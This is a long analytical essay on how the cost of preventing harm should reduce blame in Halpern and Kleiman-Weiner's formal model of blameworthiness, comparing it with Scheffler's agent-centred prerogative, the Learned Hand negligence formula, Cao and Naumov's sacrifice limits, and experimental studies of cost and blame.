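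The simplest repair is to measure all costs from a fixed baseline in which the agent performs a cheapest action, often doing nothing. The cost of any other action is then how much more it costs than the cheapest one. The choice of baseline mostly does not affect blame, because the formula uses only differences between costs, so u(w(s)) cancels out. For example, if the baseline were a world in which the scheduling agent waits, running the job at once would cost −30, asking −25 and waiting 0. Waiting would still cost 30 more than running the job at once, as long as a delay is equally bad whatever else happens.

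Negative costs can, however, make the discount negative. If the costs are −30, −25 and 0, N only has to be larger than the highest cost, 0, so it could be 10. The discount for waiting would then be (10 − 30)/10 = −2, which is meaningless as a share of blame. Measuring costs from the action with the lowest cost prevents this. We could also require N to be larger than every difference between two costs, which would work with any baseline.

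In the conference version, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the cost of an action without a baseline world, as |u(w(s, C ← a))|, the absolute value of the utility of the whole world. They require this utility to be at most 0. They do not average over causal settings, so an action can have a different cost in each setting, and they give no rule for combining these costs when an agent is unsure which setting it is in.

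Using the utility of the whole world also brings the harm back into the cost. Suppose an interruption has a utility of −1,000 and running the job at once would cause one. Running the job at once then costs 1,000, and waiting costs 1,030. The difference is still 30, but N has to be larger than 1,030, so the extra cost of waiting can reduce blame by at most about 3 per cent. The longer version avoids both problems by subtracting the utility of the original world and taking an expectation, so it is the better one to use. The blameworthiness formula is the same in both versions.

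### Whether a missed benefit is a cost

Effort, danger and emotional upheaval make an agent worse off than before. An alternative can also cost an agent something by depriving it of a gain. We can describe the delay in the scheduling example either as time the agent has to spend waiting or as the missed benefit of finishing the job today.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say whether the cost of an action includes the benefits the agent misses by taking it, but some of their examples suggest that it does not. In their discussion of intention, a student incurs a cost of 1 by studying for an exam and gains 10 from good grades and 10 from the job that follows. A philanthropist incurs an overhead of 1 by running a programme and gains 1 for each school or clinic it supports. They use "cost" and "overhead" only for what the agent gives up to act. On this reading, not studying has no cost, even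 though the student misses benefits worth 20.

The committee vote example in Friedenberg and Halpern suggests the opposite. All seven members agree that it would be better for a bill to pass, but they may benefit from voting no if it passes anyway, for example because of their constituents' opinions. Switching from no to yes would have cost one member an extra 2,000 and another an extra 500. Friedenberg and Halpern do not explain what these costs consist of, but the only reason they give for voting no is its benefit, so the cost of switching appears to be the loss of that benefit.

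A third approach counts every missed benefit as part of the cost. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, describe a system that learns probabilities and utilities from data and calculates the degree of blameworthiness from them. They define the cost of an action as its expected utility with the sign reversed, so an alternative costs more whenever the agent expects to get less from it overall. They say this gives the same blame scores as the original cost formula, since only differences between costs matter. This is true if C contains all the outcome variables, but the condition on subsets would usually forbid such a list. They leave out both conditions when they restate the definition.

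Their approach also counts losses to people the agent cares about. In one trolley case, a hundred people are on the main track, and the agent cannot tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or the agent's family. When the probability that they are the family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the degree of blameworthiness for letting the hundred die falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because diverting the trolley now costs the agent more. Most people would probably accept that excuse, even though the agent would not have been in danger.

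Other excuses are harder to accept. For an agent that always does what it most prefers, every alternative costs at least as much as what it did. If all missed benefits count as costs, the agent gets a larger discount the more it wanted to act as it did. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis. If the bomb is certain to kill Rufus, who would otherwise have lived, then δ is 1. But if the lost 100 counts as a cost of not planting the bomb, and we ignore the risk of prison, Louis's degree of blameworthiness at N = 125 is only 25/125 = 0.2. A larger inheritance would make him even less blameworthy.

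The baseline determines whether the two conditions allow this. If we measure from a world in which Louis plants the bomb, not planting it makes him worse off by 100, so Rufus's death can be one of the action-cost variables. If we measure from a world in which he does nothing, planting the bomb makes him better off, so it would have a negative cost and the conditions exclude the variable. This is a good reason to use doing nothing as the baseline, but it is not always clear what doing nothing means. If it means leaving the scheduling agent's job until night, running the job at once is a gain, so the delay can no longer be in C. Waiting then costs 0, and the agent's degree of blameworthiness rises from 0.42 to 0.6.

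A rescue case shows how much can depend on the list of variables. An agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin the agent's new shoes. Each person saved is worth 10 to the agent, the ruined shoes are worth −10.5, and the time and trouble of a rescue are worth −1 whether the agent saves one person or two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case to discuss intention, but we can also ask how blameworthy the agent is for the deaths of Tom and Jim if it saves George. If both are certain to die unless the agent saves them, δ is 1, and at N = 21 the results are:

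| What counts as a cost | Extra cost of saving Tom and Jim | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trouble | 0 | 1 |
| Time and trouble, ruined shoes | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruined shoes, George's death | 20.5 | 0.02 |
| Everything in the utility function | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The lists in the first three rows can all meet the conditions, given a suitable baseline. The last row follows Hammond and Belle and breaks the condition on subsets, because it offsets the agent's losses with the value of two more lives. Under this ban on offsetting, the cost of saving Tom and Jim can include George's death but cannot be reduced by the benefit of their survival. Tom and Jim's deaths enter the definition through δ, but δ measures only how likely the outcome is and would be the same if ten people had died.

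When nobody supplies the utilities, Hammond and Belle's system infers them from people's choices, assuming that people choose an option in proportion to its expected utility. They tried this on data from more than 1,000 players of a management game. The players did not clearly prefer the strategies that made them happiest, and the learned utility weights were almost identical to how often each outcome occurred. A cost inferred this way may therefore reflect what people usually do rather than the cost of doing something else. Hammond and Belle still consider the assumption plausible and offer other explanations for the result, such as players misreporting their strategies or not playing enough rounds to learn which ones worked.

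### Praise and the default action

Cost reduces blame, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want it to increase praise for good outcomes, because we admire someone who risks his life to help others more than someone who helps at no risk. They compare the action with a default action, a₀, which is standard or expected and usually has a low cost. They give no praise for an outcome that the agent did not intend.

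The conference version has only a sketch of a formula. In it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the degree of praiseworthiness should be δ if the action costs no more than the default, and otherwise

δ × [M + c(a) − c(a₀)] / M,

where M has a role similar to that of N. Suppose that running the job at once is the default for the scheduling agent and that the good outcome is an uninterrupted booking system. Waiting until night makes this outcome more likely by 0.6 and costs 30 more. At M = 100, waiting has a degree of praiseworthiness of 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78. But moving the bookings to a spare system, which has a probability difference of 0.8, would have a degree of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 if it also cost 30. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the result can be greater than 1 and refer readers to the full paper for a definition that deals with this.

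The full paper replaces the formula with

δ + (1 − δ) × [M + c(a) − c(a₀)] / M.

The idea is apparently to start with δ and add a share of the remaining distance to 1. But if the action costs more than the default, the fraction is greater than 1, so the formula adds more than the whole distance and the result exceeds 1 unless δ is exactly 1. Waiting gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.12, and asking the operator, with a probability difference of 0.3 and an extra cost of 5, gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.05 = 1.035. The original formula would have given both a degree below 1, so the correction makes the problem worse here.

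The final definition of praiseworthiness uses the same fraction and therefore has the same fault. It also drops the separate case for actions that cost no more than the default. If an action costs exactly as much as the default and no lower-cost action is at least as effective, its degree of praiseworthiness is 1, however little it improves the chance of the intended outcome.

A simple fix is to delete the M at the start of the fraction, which leaves [c(a) − c(a₀)]/M. For actions that cost more than the default, the degree then stays between δ and 1 as long as M is at least the extra cost. The degree becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 for waiting and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 for asking.

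Even with this repair, the formula does not work well for the kind of case that motivated it. If Bob gives up his life and thereby makes certain that Tom survives, δ is 1. Cost can increase praise only when δ is less than 1, so Bob's degree of praiseworthiness is 1, the same as that of someone who saves Tom by pressing a button. To put Bob above the person who presses the button, the formula would have to assign a degree below 1 to an action that is certain to succeed but costs nothing.

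The final definition also sensibly accounts for wasted effort. An agent may work hard mainly for some other purpose when a much easier action would have achieved the outcome just as well, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the cost of the least costly action that is at least as effective as the one performed. If the scheduling agent could have moved the job to a quieter server at a cost of 10, with the same chance of an interruption as waiting, the repaired formula would give the agent only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 for waiting. The blame formula needs no separate rule for this because it uses the largest result across the alternatives, and the less costly of two equally effective alternatives never gives a smaller result.

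Praise depends heavily on which action we regard as the default. If hospitals expected such jobs to run at night, waiting would be the default, and the scheduling agent would earn no praise for keeping the booking system uninterrupted, whether it waited or asked the operator. With the same costs and N = 100, its degree of blameworthiness for running the job at once would still be 0.42, because the blame formula does not use a default.

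## Choosing how much cost should count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the cost parameter N to be larger than every cost but otherwise leave its value open. They call the size of the reduction in blame "somewhat subjective" and expect N to depend on the situation. Friedenberg and Halpern likewise treat N as a weight that balances cost against the probability difference in a given scenario. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and cost in the scheduling example and still disagree about whether the agent's degree of blameworthiness is closer to 0.25 or to 0.6.

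Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because people differ on how much an agent should give up to prevent harm. But a badly chosen N can also distort the result in ways unrelated to anyone's moral views.

### Units, extra options and the size of the harm

The formula subtracts costs from N, so N must be in the same units as the costs, and the units of a utility function are arbitrary. If we halve every utility, we describe the same preferences on a different scale, but waiting until night now costs the scheduling agent 15 instead of 30. If N stays at 100, the agent's degree of blameworthiness for an interruption rises from 0.42 to 0.6 × 85/100 = 0.51. If we double every utility instead, the degree falls to 0.27, and asking the operator becomes the alternative that determines it.

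The choice of N matters most when a system learns utilities from data. In *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), costs come from learned utilities, so a suitable N depends on their scale. Users can also apply the same model to a new scenario by replacing the probabilities of the contexts. This changes the expected costs, so an N that was large enough before may be too small.

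One solution is to tie N to the highest cost, for example by setting it to 1.25 times that cost, so that halving every utility also halves N and leaves blame unchanged. But adding a useless option can then raise the agent's degree of blameworthiness. In the scheduling example, N would be 1.25 × 30 = 37.5. Waiting gives 0.6 × 7.5/37.5 = 0.12 and asking gives 0.3 × 32.5/37.5 = 0.26, so the degree is the larger value, 0.26. Now suppose the agent could also have rented a second data centre at a cost of 1,000, where the job would still have had a 0.8 chance of interrupting the booking system. This useless option raises N to 1,250 and the degree to 0.6 × 1,220/1,250, or about 0.59.

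The rule also fails when there is only one alternative. If the agent's action cost nothing, N is always 1.25 times the cost of that alternative, so the discount is always 0.2. Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying, would have a degree of 0.2, and so would someone who could have saved Tom by walking across a room, provided that walking had some cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced costs to distinguish such cases.

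Useless options cause trouble even if we choose N by hand, because it has to be larger than every cost. Once the data centre is on the list, we can no longer use N = 100. We need a value above 1,000, which makes the degree at least 0.58. The simplest repair is to drop this condition and make the discount 0 whenever the extra cost is larger than N:

cost discount = max(0, 1 − extra cost / N).

The data centre then has no effect on N. This version also gives N a clear meaning, as the extra cost at which an excuse becomes complete. Bob's degree can now be exactly 0, which the original definition does not allow. The rest of this section uses this version, which gives the same results as the original whenever N is larger than every cost.

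The discount also ignores how bad the outcome is. Suppose the scheduling agent's job threatened a café's table bookings instead of a hospital's appointments, with the same probabilities and costs. At N = 100, the agent's degree of blameworthiness would still be 0.42. Yet a delay that costs 30 is a better excuse for risking a few lost dinners than for risking missed operations. Considering the seriousness of the outcome separately from the degree would not fix this, because the strength of the excuse itself depends on what is at stake. We could raise N by hand for the hospital, but a rule for calculating N from the harm would be better.

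### Scheffler's multiplier

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar problem as an objection to consequentialism. In its strictest form, consequentialism requires an agent always to do whatever has the best results overall. The agent's own interests count no more than anyone else's, so it must accept any cost that prevents a greater loss to others. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits people to give extra weight to their own interests.

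Under Scheffler's prerogative, what an agent may do depends on how the agent's sacrifice compares with what is at stake for others. In an essay he added to the revised edition, he stated this with a multiplier, M. An agent may do what it prefers unless some alternative would be better overall and would spare others a loss more than M times the extra cost to the agent. Scheffler rejected a prerogative that would give people half their time off from morality, because it would divide each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and the egoist could do anything.

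To apply this to the scheduling agent, we need a number H for how bad an interruption would be for other people, in the same units as the agent's costs. Suppose H is 200. Waiting reduces the chance of an interruption by 0.6 compared with running the job at once, so it spares others an expected loss of 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is four times the extra cost of 30. If M is less than 4, the agent is not permitted to run the job at once. If M is 4 or more, the cost excuses the agent from waiting, but it may still have to ask the operator. Asking spares others an expected loss of 60 at a cost of 5, so the agent is excused from asking only if M is at least 12.

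In general, the extra cost of an alternative becomes a complete excuse when it reaches δH/M, where δ is the probability difference. N is the extra cost at which an excuse becomes complete, so Scheffler's prerogative implies that

N = δ × H / M.

If we put this into the blameworthiness formula, the result for each alternative simplifies to

δ − M × (extra cost) / H,

or 0 if this is negative. N now differs between alternatives. The definition already compares the action with one alternative at a time, so this is easy to accommodate. The scheduling agent's degree of blameworthiness then depends on M and H as follows:

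| Multiplier M | H = 20 | H = 200 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Halving every utility does not change these results, because it halves both the costs and H. The useless data centre does not change them either. The agent is less blameworthy when its job threatens a café than when it threatens a hospital, without anyone adjusting N by hand.

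This rule also explains why different values of N seem right for Bob. Suppose Bob's death would cost him 1,000 and Tom's death would be equally bad for Tom. With M = 1, N is 1,000 and Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0, which fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdict. If Bob could have saved a hundred people by dying, H would be 100,000, so even with M = 10, N would be 10,000 and his degree of blameworthiness would be 0.9.

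However, we now have to choose M, and Scheffler does not say how large it should be. He calls the mathematical precision of his proposal "wholly artificial" and leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. But we could use the same M in many different situations, whereas a fixed N would soon give strange results. A more serious difficulty is that H requires us to compare one person's losses with another's. The original definition needs only the agent's own utilities and leaves that comparison to whoever chooses N.

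The rule also covers only part of what Scheffler's prerogative permits. He always allows an agent to do what is best overall, so an agent may pull the lever in the trolley problem if it is best that one person dies and five are saved. The blameworthiness formula still makes the agent fully blameworthy for the death of the man on the side track, because doing nothing would have cost the agent no more than pulling the lever. No value of N changes this, because N reduces blame only for the agent's own costs, which don't include the deaths of the five.

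### The Learned Hand formula

American negligence law has a similar rule that gives the agent's costs no extra weight. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines badly. It broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had left the evening before. If he had been on board, he could have found the damage and called for help, and two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner partly responsible for the sinking.

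Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P × L.

The condition B < PL works if the precaution would remove the whole risk. Many precautions only reduce it, and then it makes sense to replace P with the reduction in probability, δ. For example, waiting until night still leaves a 0.2 chance of an interruption, so its cost of 30 should be compared with 0.6 × 200 = 120 rather than 0.8 × 200 = 160. The condition then becomes B < δL, which is Scheffler's condition with M = 1. Under this condition, N is 120 for waiting and 60 for asking, and the scheduling agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.45.

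The Hand formula, however, does not produce degrees. The agent would be just as negligent if waiting cost 119 as if it cost 1. Under the blameworthiness formula with N = 120, waiting would contribute 0.005 in the first case and 0.595 in the second. Negligence law needs a definite answer because someone has to pay. The Second Circuit did divide the loss from the sinking into thirds, but it did so because it held three companies responsible, not because of how much smaller the burden was than the expected injury.

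Hand relied on the circumstances of the case and did not put numbers on any of his variables. Daylight was short, wartime traffic was heavy, and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. The bargee had been away for 21 hours and had invented a story to explain his absence. Hand noted that the risk changes with place and time, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. The answer therefore varies with the situation even though the burden always gets the same weight. This is an advantage over an adjustable N, because people who disagree about a case have to argue about its facts.

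But Hand also thought that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that he must be able to go ashore at times. Hand left open whether the bargee had to stay on board at night, which custom might decide. We could include the bargee's loss of freedom in B, but it would be hard to put a figure on it. Even in the case the formula comes from, the court decided only that a bargee should have been on board during working hours, unless he had an excuse.

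### Kagan's objections

Whether M should be larger than 1 depends on whether agents may favour themselves at all. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), argues that Scheffler fails to show that they may. Scheffler's reason is that people naturally care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would, and that morality should take account of this. Kagan replies that people may favour themselves without being entitled to. And if morality had to reflect the full strength of people's concern for themselves, no finite M would be large enough. Scheffler rejects egoism, so he needs a reason to give this concern extra but limited weight.

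Kagan suggests two ways to provide one. Perhaps a moral requirement is not genuine if people have no motivation to follow it, or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and would not survive without some freedom from impartial demands. He is not sure that either argument works. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that a successful defence of such permissions would have to appeal to the cost of acting morally, and he rejects the versions of this appeal that he considers. If he is right, M should be 1, as in the Hand formula.

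However, this conclusion concerns what agents must do, whereas N concerns how much we should blame them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, some philosophers hold that an agent who does something wrong may not be to blame for it, for example because it could not have known that the act was wrong. We might similarly think that Bob ought to give up his life to save two strangers but blame him very little if he doesn't. A multiplier larger than 1 is therefore easier to defend as part of a measure of blame than as part of a theory of what is right. But it still needs an argument, and the difficulty people have in making large sacrifices seems more relevant to blame than to permission.

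Kagan also objects that the prerogative allows agents to cause harm as well as to let it happen. Most of us think we don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to permit keeping the money, it also seems to permit killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because in both cases the agent would be $10,000 better off and someone would die.

Scheffler replies that the costs are not really equal. People usually find it harder to give up money they already have than to do without money they have never had. And a normal person who killed his uncle would have to live with horror, guilt and the risk of prison, so he would lose little or nothing by leaving his uncle alive. Scheffler recognizes that this reply depends on the agent having normal feelings. It would not work for a killer or an artificial agent without them. He also considers adding a ban on harming others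 for one's own ends when the harm does not produce the best results overall.

Choosing a different N cannot solve this problem for the blameworthiness formula, because both agents have the same degree of blameworthiness at any N if a missed inheritance counts as a cost. But measuring costs against doing nothing, which removed Louis's excuse for killing Rufus, offers a solution that Scheffler's prerogative lacks. The killer then has a degree of 1 at any N, while the person who keeps his savings can still cite the $10,000 that the rescue would have cost him.

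### Larger costs and repeated demands

A fixed multiplier gives small and large sacrifices the same relative weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which the multiplier increases with the cost. For example, someone might be permitted to avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great, but to save his own legs or life if it is less than twenty or thirty times as great. On some views, nobody is ever required to bear certain costs, such as being tortured to death, however many lives this would save. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises an objection to Scheffler's account and replaces his fixed proportion with a non-proportional relationship between values, costs and reasons.

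If M increases with the cost, N shrinks as the cost grows, so blame falls faster than linearly. Suppose an agent could certainly prevent a harm of 20,000 that would otherwise certainly happen. With M = 5, N is 4,000, and a cost of 1,000 leaves a degree of blameworthiness of 0.75. If M is 25 for a cost this large, N is 800, which is less than the cost, so the degree of blameworthiness is 0. For costs that no one is ever required to bear, we would have to set the discount to 0 directly, because no finite M makes it 0 for every H.

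None of these views specifies how blame should fall as cost rises from zero to the point where the excuse is complete. Scheffler, Kagan and Hand ask whether an agent met a requirement, which needs only a threshold to answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner chose the straight line but do not argue for it over other shapes. Experiments can show how steeply people's blame falls, but people may excuse more or less than they should.

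Another difficulty arises when an agent faces the same demand repeatedly. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example, you can save a drowning child at the cost of dirty clothes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually imagine this happening once, whereas someone who saves one person from famine can always save another. The scheduling agent may also have to decide every day whether to delay a job. Waiting costs 30 each time and spares others an expected loss of 120. Over a hundred days, waiting costs 3,000 and spares others an expected loss of 12,000. The ratio is still four to one, so with any M below 4, the agent will never have done enough. If we think that at some point it should have, we need a limit on total cost as well as a multiplier.

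### A fixed limit on sacrifice

Instead of discounting blame, Cao and Naumov, in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2022), set a limit, s, on how much an agent has to sacrifice. In their definition, an agent is blameable for an outcome with limit s if two conditions hold:

- The outcome happened.
- The agent had an action costing at most s that would have ruled out the outcome, whatever the other agents did and whatever happened by chance.

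(For groups, they add that no smaller part of the group could have prevented the outcome within the same limit.)

They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of three actions and a fire may start. Alice's actions cost 100, 5 and 0, and Bob's cost 10, 3 and 0. Alice chooses the action that costs 5, Bob chooses the one that costs nothing, and the fire starts. Alice's most expensive action would have prevented it whatever Bob did, and she had no cheaper way to be sure of preventing it. She is therefore blameable if the limit is 100 but not if it is 50. Bob had no action that would have prevented the fire, so he is not blameable at any limit. (Together they could have prevented it for 8, by adding her 5 to his 3.)

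Raising the limit can make an agent blameable but can never excuse it, so an agent that could have prevented an outcome has a lowest limit at which it becomes blameable. For Alice and the fire, that limit is 100. An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019), treats s as the degree of blameworthiness. A higher s means that prevention would have cost more and the agent deserves less blame, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

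A limit is easy to state in advance. A hospital could tell the operator of the scheduling agent that jobs must wait if the delay costs no more than 40, and both sides would know what counted as an excuse. But under Cao and Naumov's definition, an agent is blameable only if it had an action that was certain to prevent the outcome. Waiting and asking both leave some chance of an interruption, so the scheduling agent is not blameable at any limit.

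We can adapt their idea to uncertain outcomes by taking the largest probability difference among the alternatives that cost no more than s. The scheduling agent's degree of blameworthiness is then 0 if s is below 5, 0.3 if s is at least 5 but below 30, and 0.6 if s is 30 or more. Cost has no effect within the limit, but a small increase that takes an alternative over the limit can have a large effect. With s = 30, an increase in the cost of waiting from 30 to 31 would halve the agent's degree from 0.6 to 0.3. With the linear discount and N = 100, the same increase would lower it only from 0.42 to 0.414. A fixed limit therefore works best when costs are easy to measure, as with a budget or a deadline, and less well when they are rough estimates.

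Cao and Naumov do not say how to choose s, and a single value for all outcomes would ignore the size of the harm, just as a fixed N does. One of their examples is whether you should climb onto a roof to save a kitten. A climb that is too dangerous to make for a kitten may not be too dangerous to make for a child. If we set s to δH/M for each alternative, the limit would excuse the agent from exactly the alternatives that Scheffler's prerogative does not require, but we would again have to choose M.

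Cao and Naumov support the idea of such a limit with a passage from Kagan's book that concludes "morality can exact so much, and no more". The passage explains why people find a limit attractive, but it describes what a moderate might argue, and Kagan is not a moderate. In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) calls the book a sustained attack on two beliefs of ordinary morality, one of which is that there are limits to the sacrifices we must make for others. Kagan would not accept any value of s that stopped an agent from doing the most good.

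### Absolute and relative cost

Cao and Naumov's limit applies to the absolute cost of preventing the outcome, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the relative cost, which is the cost of prevention minus the cost of what the agent did. In Cao and Naumov's example, a company pays $100,000 for a safety device that leaves some risk of an accident. A version costing $100,001 would have removed that risk. If an accident happens, the absolute cost of preventing it was $100,001, which suggests little blame, but the relative cost was only $1, which suggests a lot. Cao and Naumov think relative cost is probably the better measure here.

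They would prefer absolute cost if the company had spent the $100,000 on a new warehouse instead. The safer device would still have cost only $1 more than what the company bought, but it would be odd to say that the company failed to spend a dollar on safety, because it would also have had to give up the warehouse. The cheaper device, by contrast, provides only protection that the safer device also provides.

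To see how much this matters, suppose an accident has a 0.5 chance without any device, a 0.1 chance with the cheaper device and no chance with the better one. At N = 110,000, relative cost in dollars gives these results:

| What the company did | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| Spent nothing | 0.045 |
| Spent $100,000 on a warehouse | 0.5 |
| Spent $100,000 on the cheaper device | 0.1 |

Building a warehouse makes the company eleven times as blameworthy as spending nothing, although the risk of an accident is the same. We can correct this by including the loss of the warehouse in the cost of buying a device instead. If the warehouse is worth what it cost, the extra cost of the better device is then $100,001, and the company's degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.045. So relative cost can handle the warehouse too, but only if it includes benefits that the agent would have had to give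 up. If we counted every such benefit, we would also excuse Louis for killing his cousin, so we would still have to exclude gains that come from the harm itself.

The third row of the table is harder to correct. The company that bought the cheaper device reduced the risk by four-fifths, yet it is more than twice as blameworthy as the company that spent nothing. Relative cost greatly reduces the blame of the company that spent nothing, because it would have had to pay the whole price, but barely reduces the blame of the company that had already paid most of it. This happens because N is close to the price of the devices. At N = 1,000,000, the company that spent nothing has a degree of 0.45, while the one with the cheaper device still has 0.1. A low N can therefore make an agent who takes most of a precaution more blameworthy than one who takes none, which is a reason to avoid a low N when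 agents can choose how careful to be.

Absolute cost also has to be measured from some baseline. Cao and Naumov consider an agent that can either let someone die at a cost of 99 or save the person at a cost of 100. Intuitively, saving the person requires a sacrifice of 1, not 100. They therefore require every game to include an action that costs nothing, which in effect measures costs from the cheapest option. If the law had required the company to buy at least the cheaper device, both the absolute and the relative cost of the better one would have been $1. The two measures also agree for the scheduling agent, because running the job at once was its cheapest option.

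## What experiments show about cost and blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced the cost discount because people would not usually blame Bob for Tom's death. Experiments can test that claim, but the ones Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say they hope to run are about praise, specifically how people judge a good deed when an almost equally effective action would have taken less effort. The published experiments that come closest to testing the discount on blame vary the effort or difficulty of preventing harm, and none estimates N.

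A direct test would keep the probabilities fixed and vary only the extra cost. Suppose the scheduling agent's only alternative is to wait until night, which lowers the probability of an interruption by 0.6. If N is 100, the agent's degree of blameworthiness should be 0.6 when waiting costs nothing, 0.42 when it costs 30 and 0.24 when it costs 60. Participants' ratings would also give an estimate of N. If they blamed the agent 70 per cent as much at a cost of 30 as at no cost, N would be 30/(1 − 0.7) = 100. If blame falls in a straight line as cost rises, every cost we try should give the same estimate of N.

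Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2015 trolley experiments give less direct evidence. They varied how many people the agent could save and whether the agent's brother was on the track. Losing a brother is a heavy personal cost, but participants judged whether an action was morally permissible, not how much blame the agent deserved. Someone who thinks sparing the brother is permissible may blame the agent a little or not at all. Putting the brother on the track also changes more than the agent's costs, because many people think we have special duties to our families.

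### Obligation and capacity

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a "path model" of how people judge blame. As Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, people first decide whether an agent caused the bad outcome and then whether it did so intentionally. If the agent caused it intentionally, they consider how far its reasons justify what it did. If the agent caused it unintentionally, they ask whether it had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the outcome.

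This summary has no separate step for cost, but cost could enter at several points. Bob chose to do nothing, so people may excuse him because wanting to live is a good reason. The scheduling agent did not intend an interruption, so people would excuse the agent only if they thought it had no obligation to accept such a long delay, or that the delay made waiting practically impossible.

The blameworthiness formula accounts for capacity through the probability difference but has no term for obligation. If a passer-by and the hospital's own technician could both have prevented an interruption at the same cost, it assigns them the same degree of blameworthiness, although most of us would blame the technician more.

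Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the path model in a preregistered experiment with 199 American participants acting as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four cases in which a generative AI system had contributed to a harm, such as a data loss or a fake kidnapping. They answered yes-or-no questions about what each party had caused and intended, and whether it had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. They then divided the fault in percentages between the victim, the user and the deployer, which is the company that provides the system.

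For parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the answers predicted who was more at fault but not by how much:

| Prediction | Pairs of parties | Prediction correct | Correct if shares are shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party with more of the two factors (obligation, capacity) gets at least as much fault | 381 | 84.0% | 57.6% |
| Parties with identical answers get shares within 10 points of each other | 287 | 37.3% | 26.9% |

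Something besides these yes-or-no answers must therefore affect the size of the shares. Cost is one candidate, but Nguyen and colleagues did not vary it. They also gave obligation and capacity equal weight, so the result does not show how much capacity matters on its own.

Percentage shares would be a poor way to estimate N in any case, because they depend on who else can be assigned fault. In an earlier phase, participants could also assign fault to the AI system, and 36 per cent of them did so at least once. One juror gave the victim 10 per cent of the fault, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. After learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, the same juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the deployer 30 and the user 45. The victim's share more than doubled, but nobody's options or costs had changed, so each agent's degree of blameworthiness under the formula would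 have stayed the same.

### The effort of checking first

*The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that cost matters. It studies people who cause harm because they did not find something out. In one story, Rose is on her way to the dentist and takes the only free parking space, which turns out to be reserved for people with disabilities. A man who needs the space misses his weekly therapy.

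In the low-effort version, Rose only had to read a sign to find out. In the high-effort version, she would have had to wait to ask a parking attendant who was on his lunch break. Each participant read one version of one of three stories and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the agent was responsible for the outcome.

The analysis included 293 responses. The odds of a lower responsibility rating were 1.92 times as high in the high-effort version (p = 0.023). Participants who thought checking would have been harder also tended to hold the agent less responsible, but the correlation was weak (−0.305). People therefore assign less responsibility when prevention takes more effort, as the definition predicts for blame, but effort explains only a small part of the differences between their ratings.

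The high-effort version may also have changed more than the cost. Some participants may have blamed the absent attendant, or doubted that waiting for him would have helped. In both versions, Rose could also have avoided the harm by not parking there. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, making a check more costly reduces blame only if checking is the decisive alternative. For the scheduling agent at N = 100, the decisive alternative is waiting until night. If asking the operator cost 50 instead of 5, asking would contribute only 0.15, but waiting would still contribute 0.42, so the agent's degree of blameworthiness would not change. If participants were following the formula, they must have thought that Rose's main failure was not checking.

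Kovacevic and colleagues think people use cost as evidence of how much the agent cares about others. Skipping a check that takes two seconds suggests that the agent does not care, while skipping one that takes an hour is only weak evidence of this. In another of their studies, participants' answers about how much the agent cared about finding out had a strong negative correlation with responsibility (−0.681). That study did not vary effort, though, so it does not show that effort reduces responsibility by changing how caring the agent seems.

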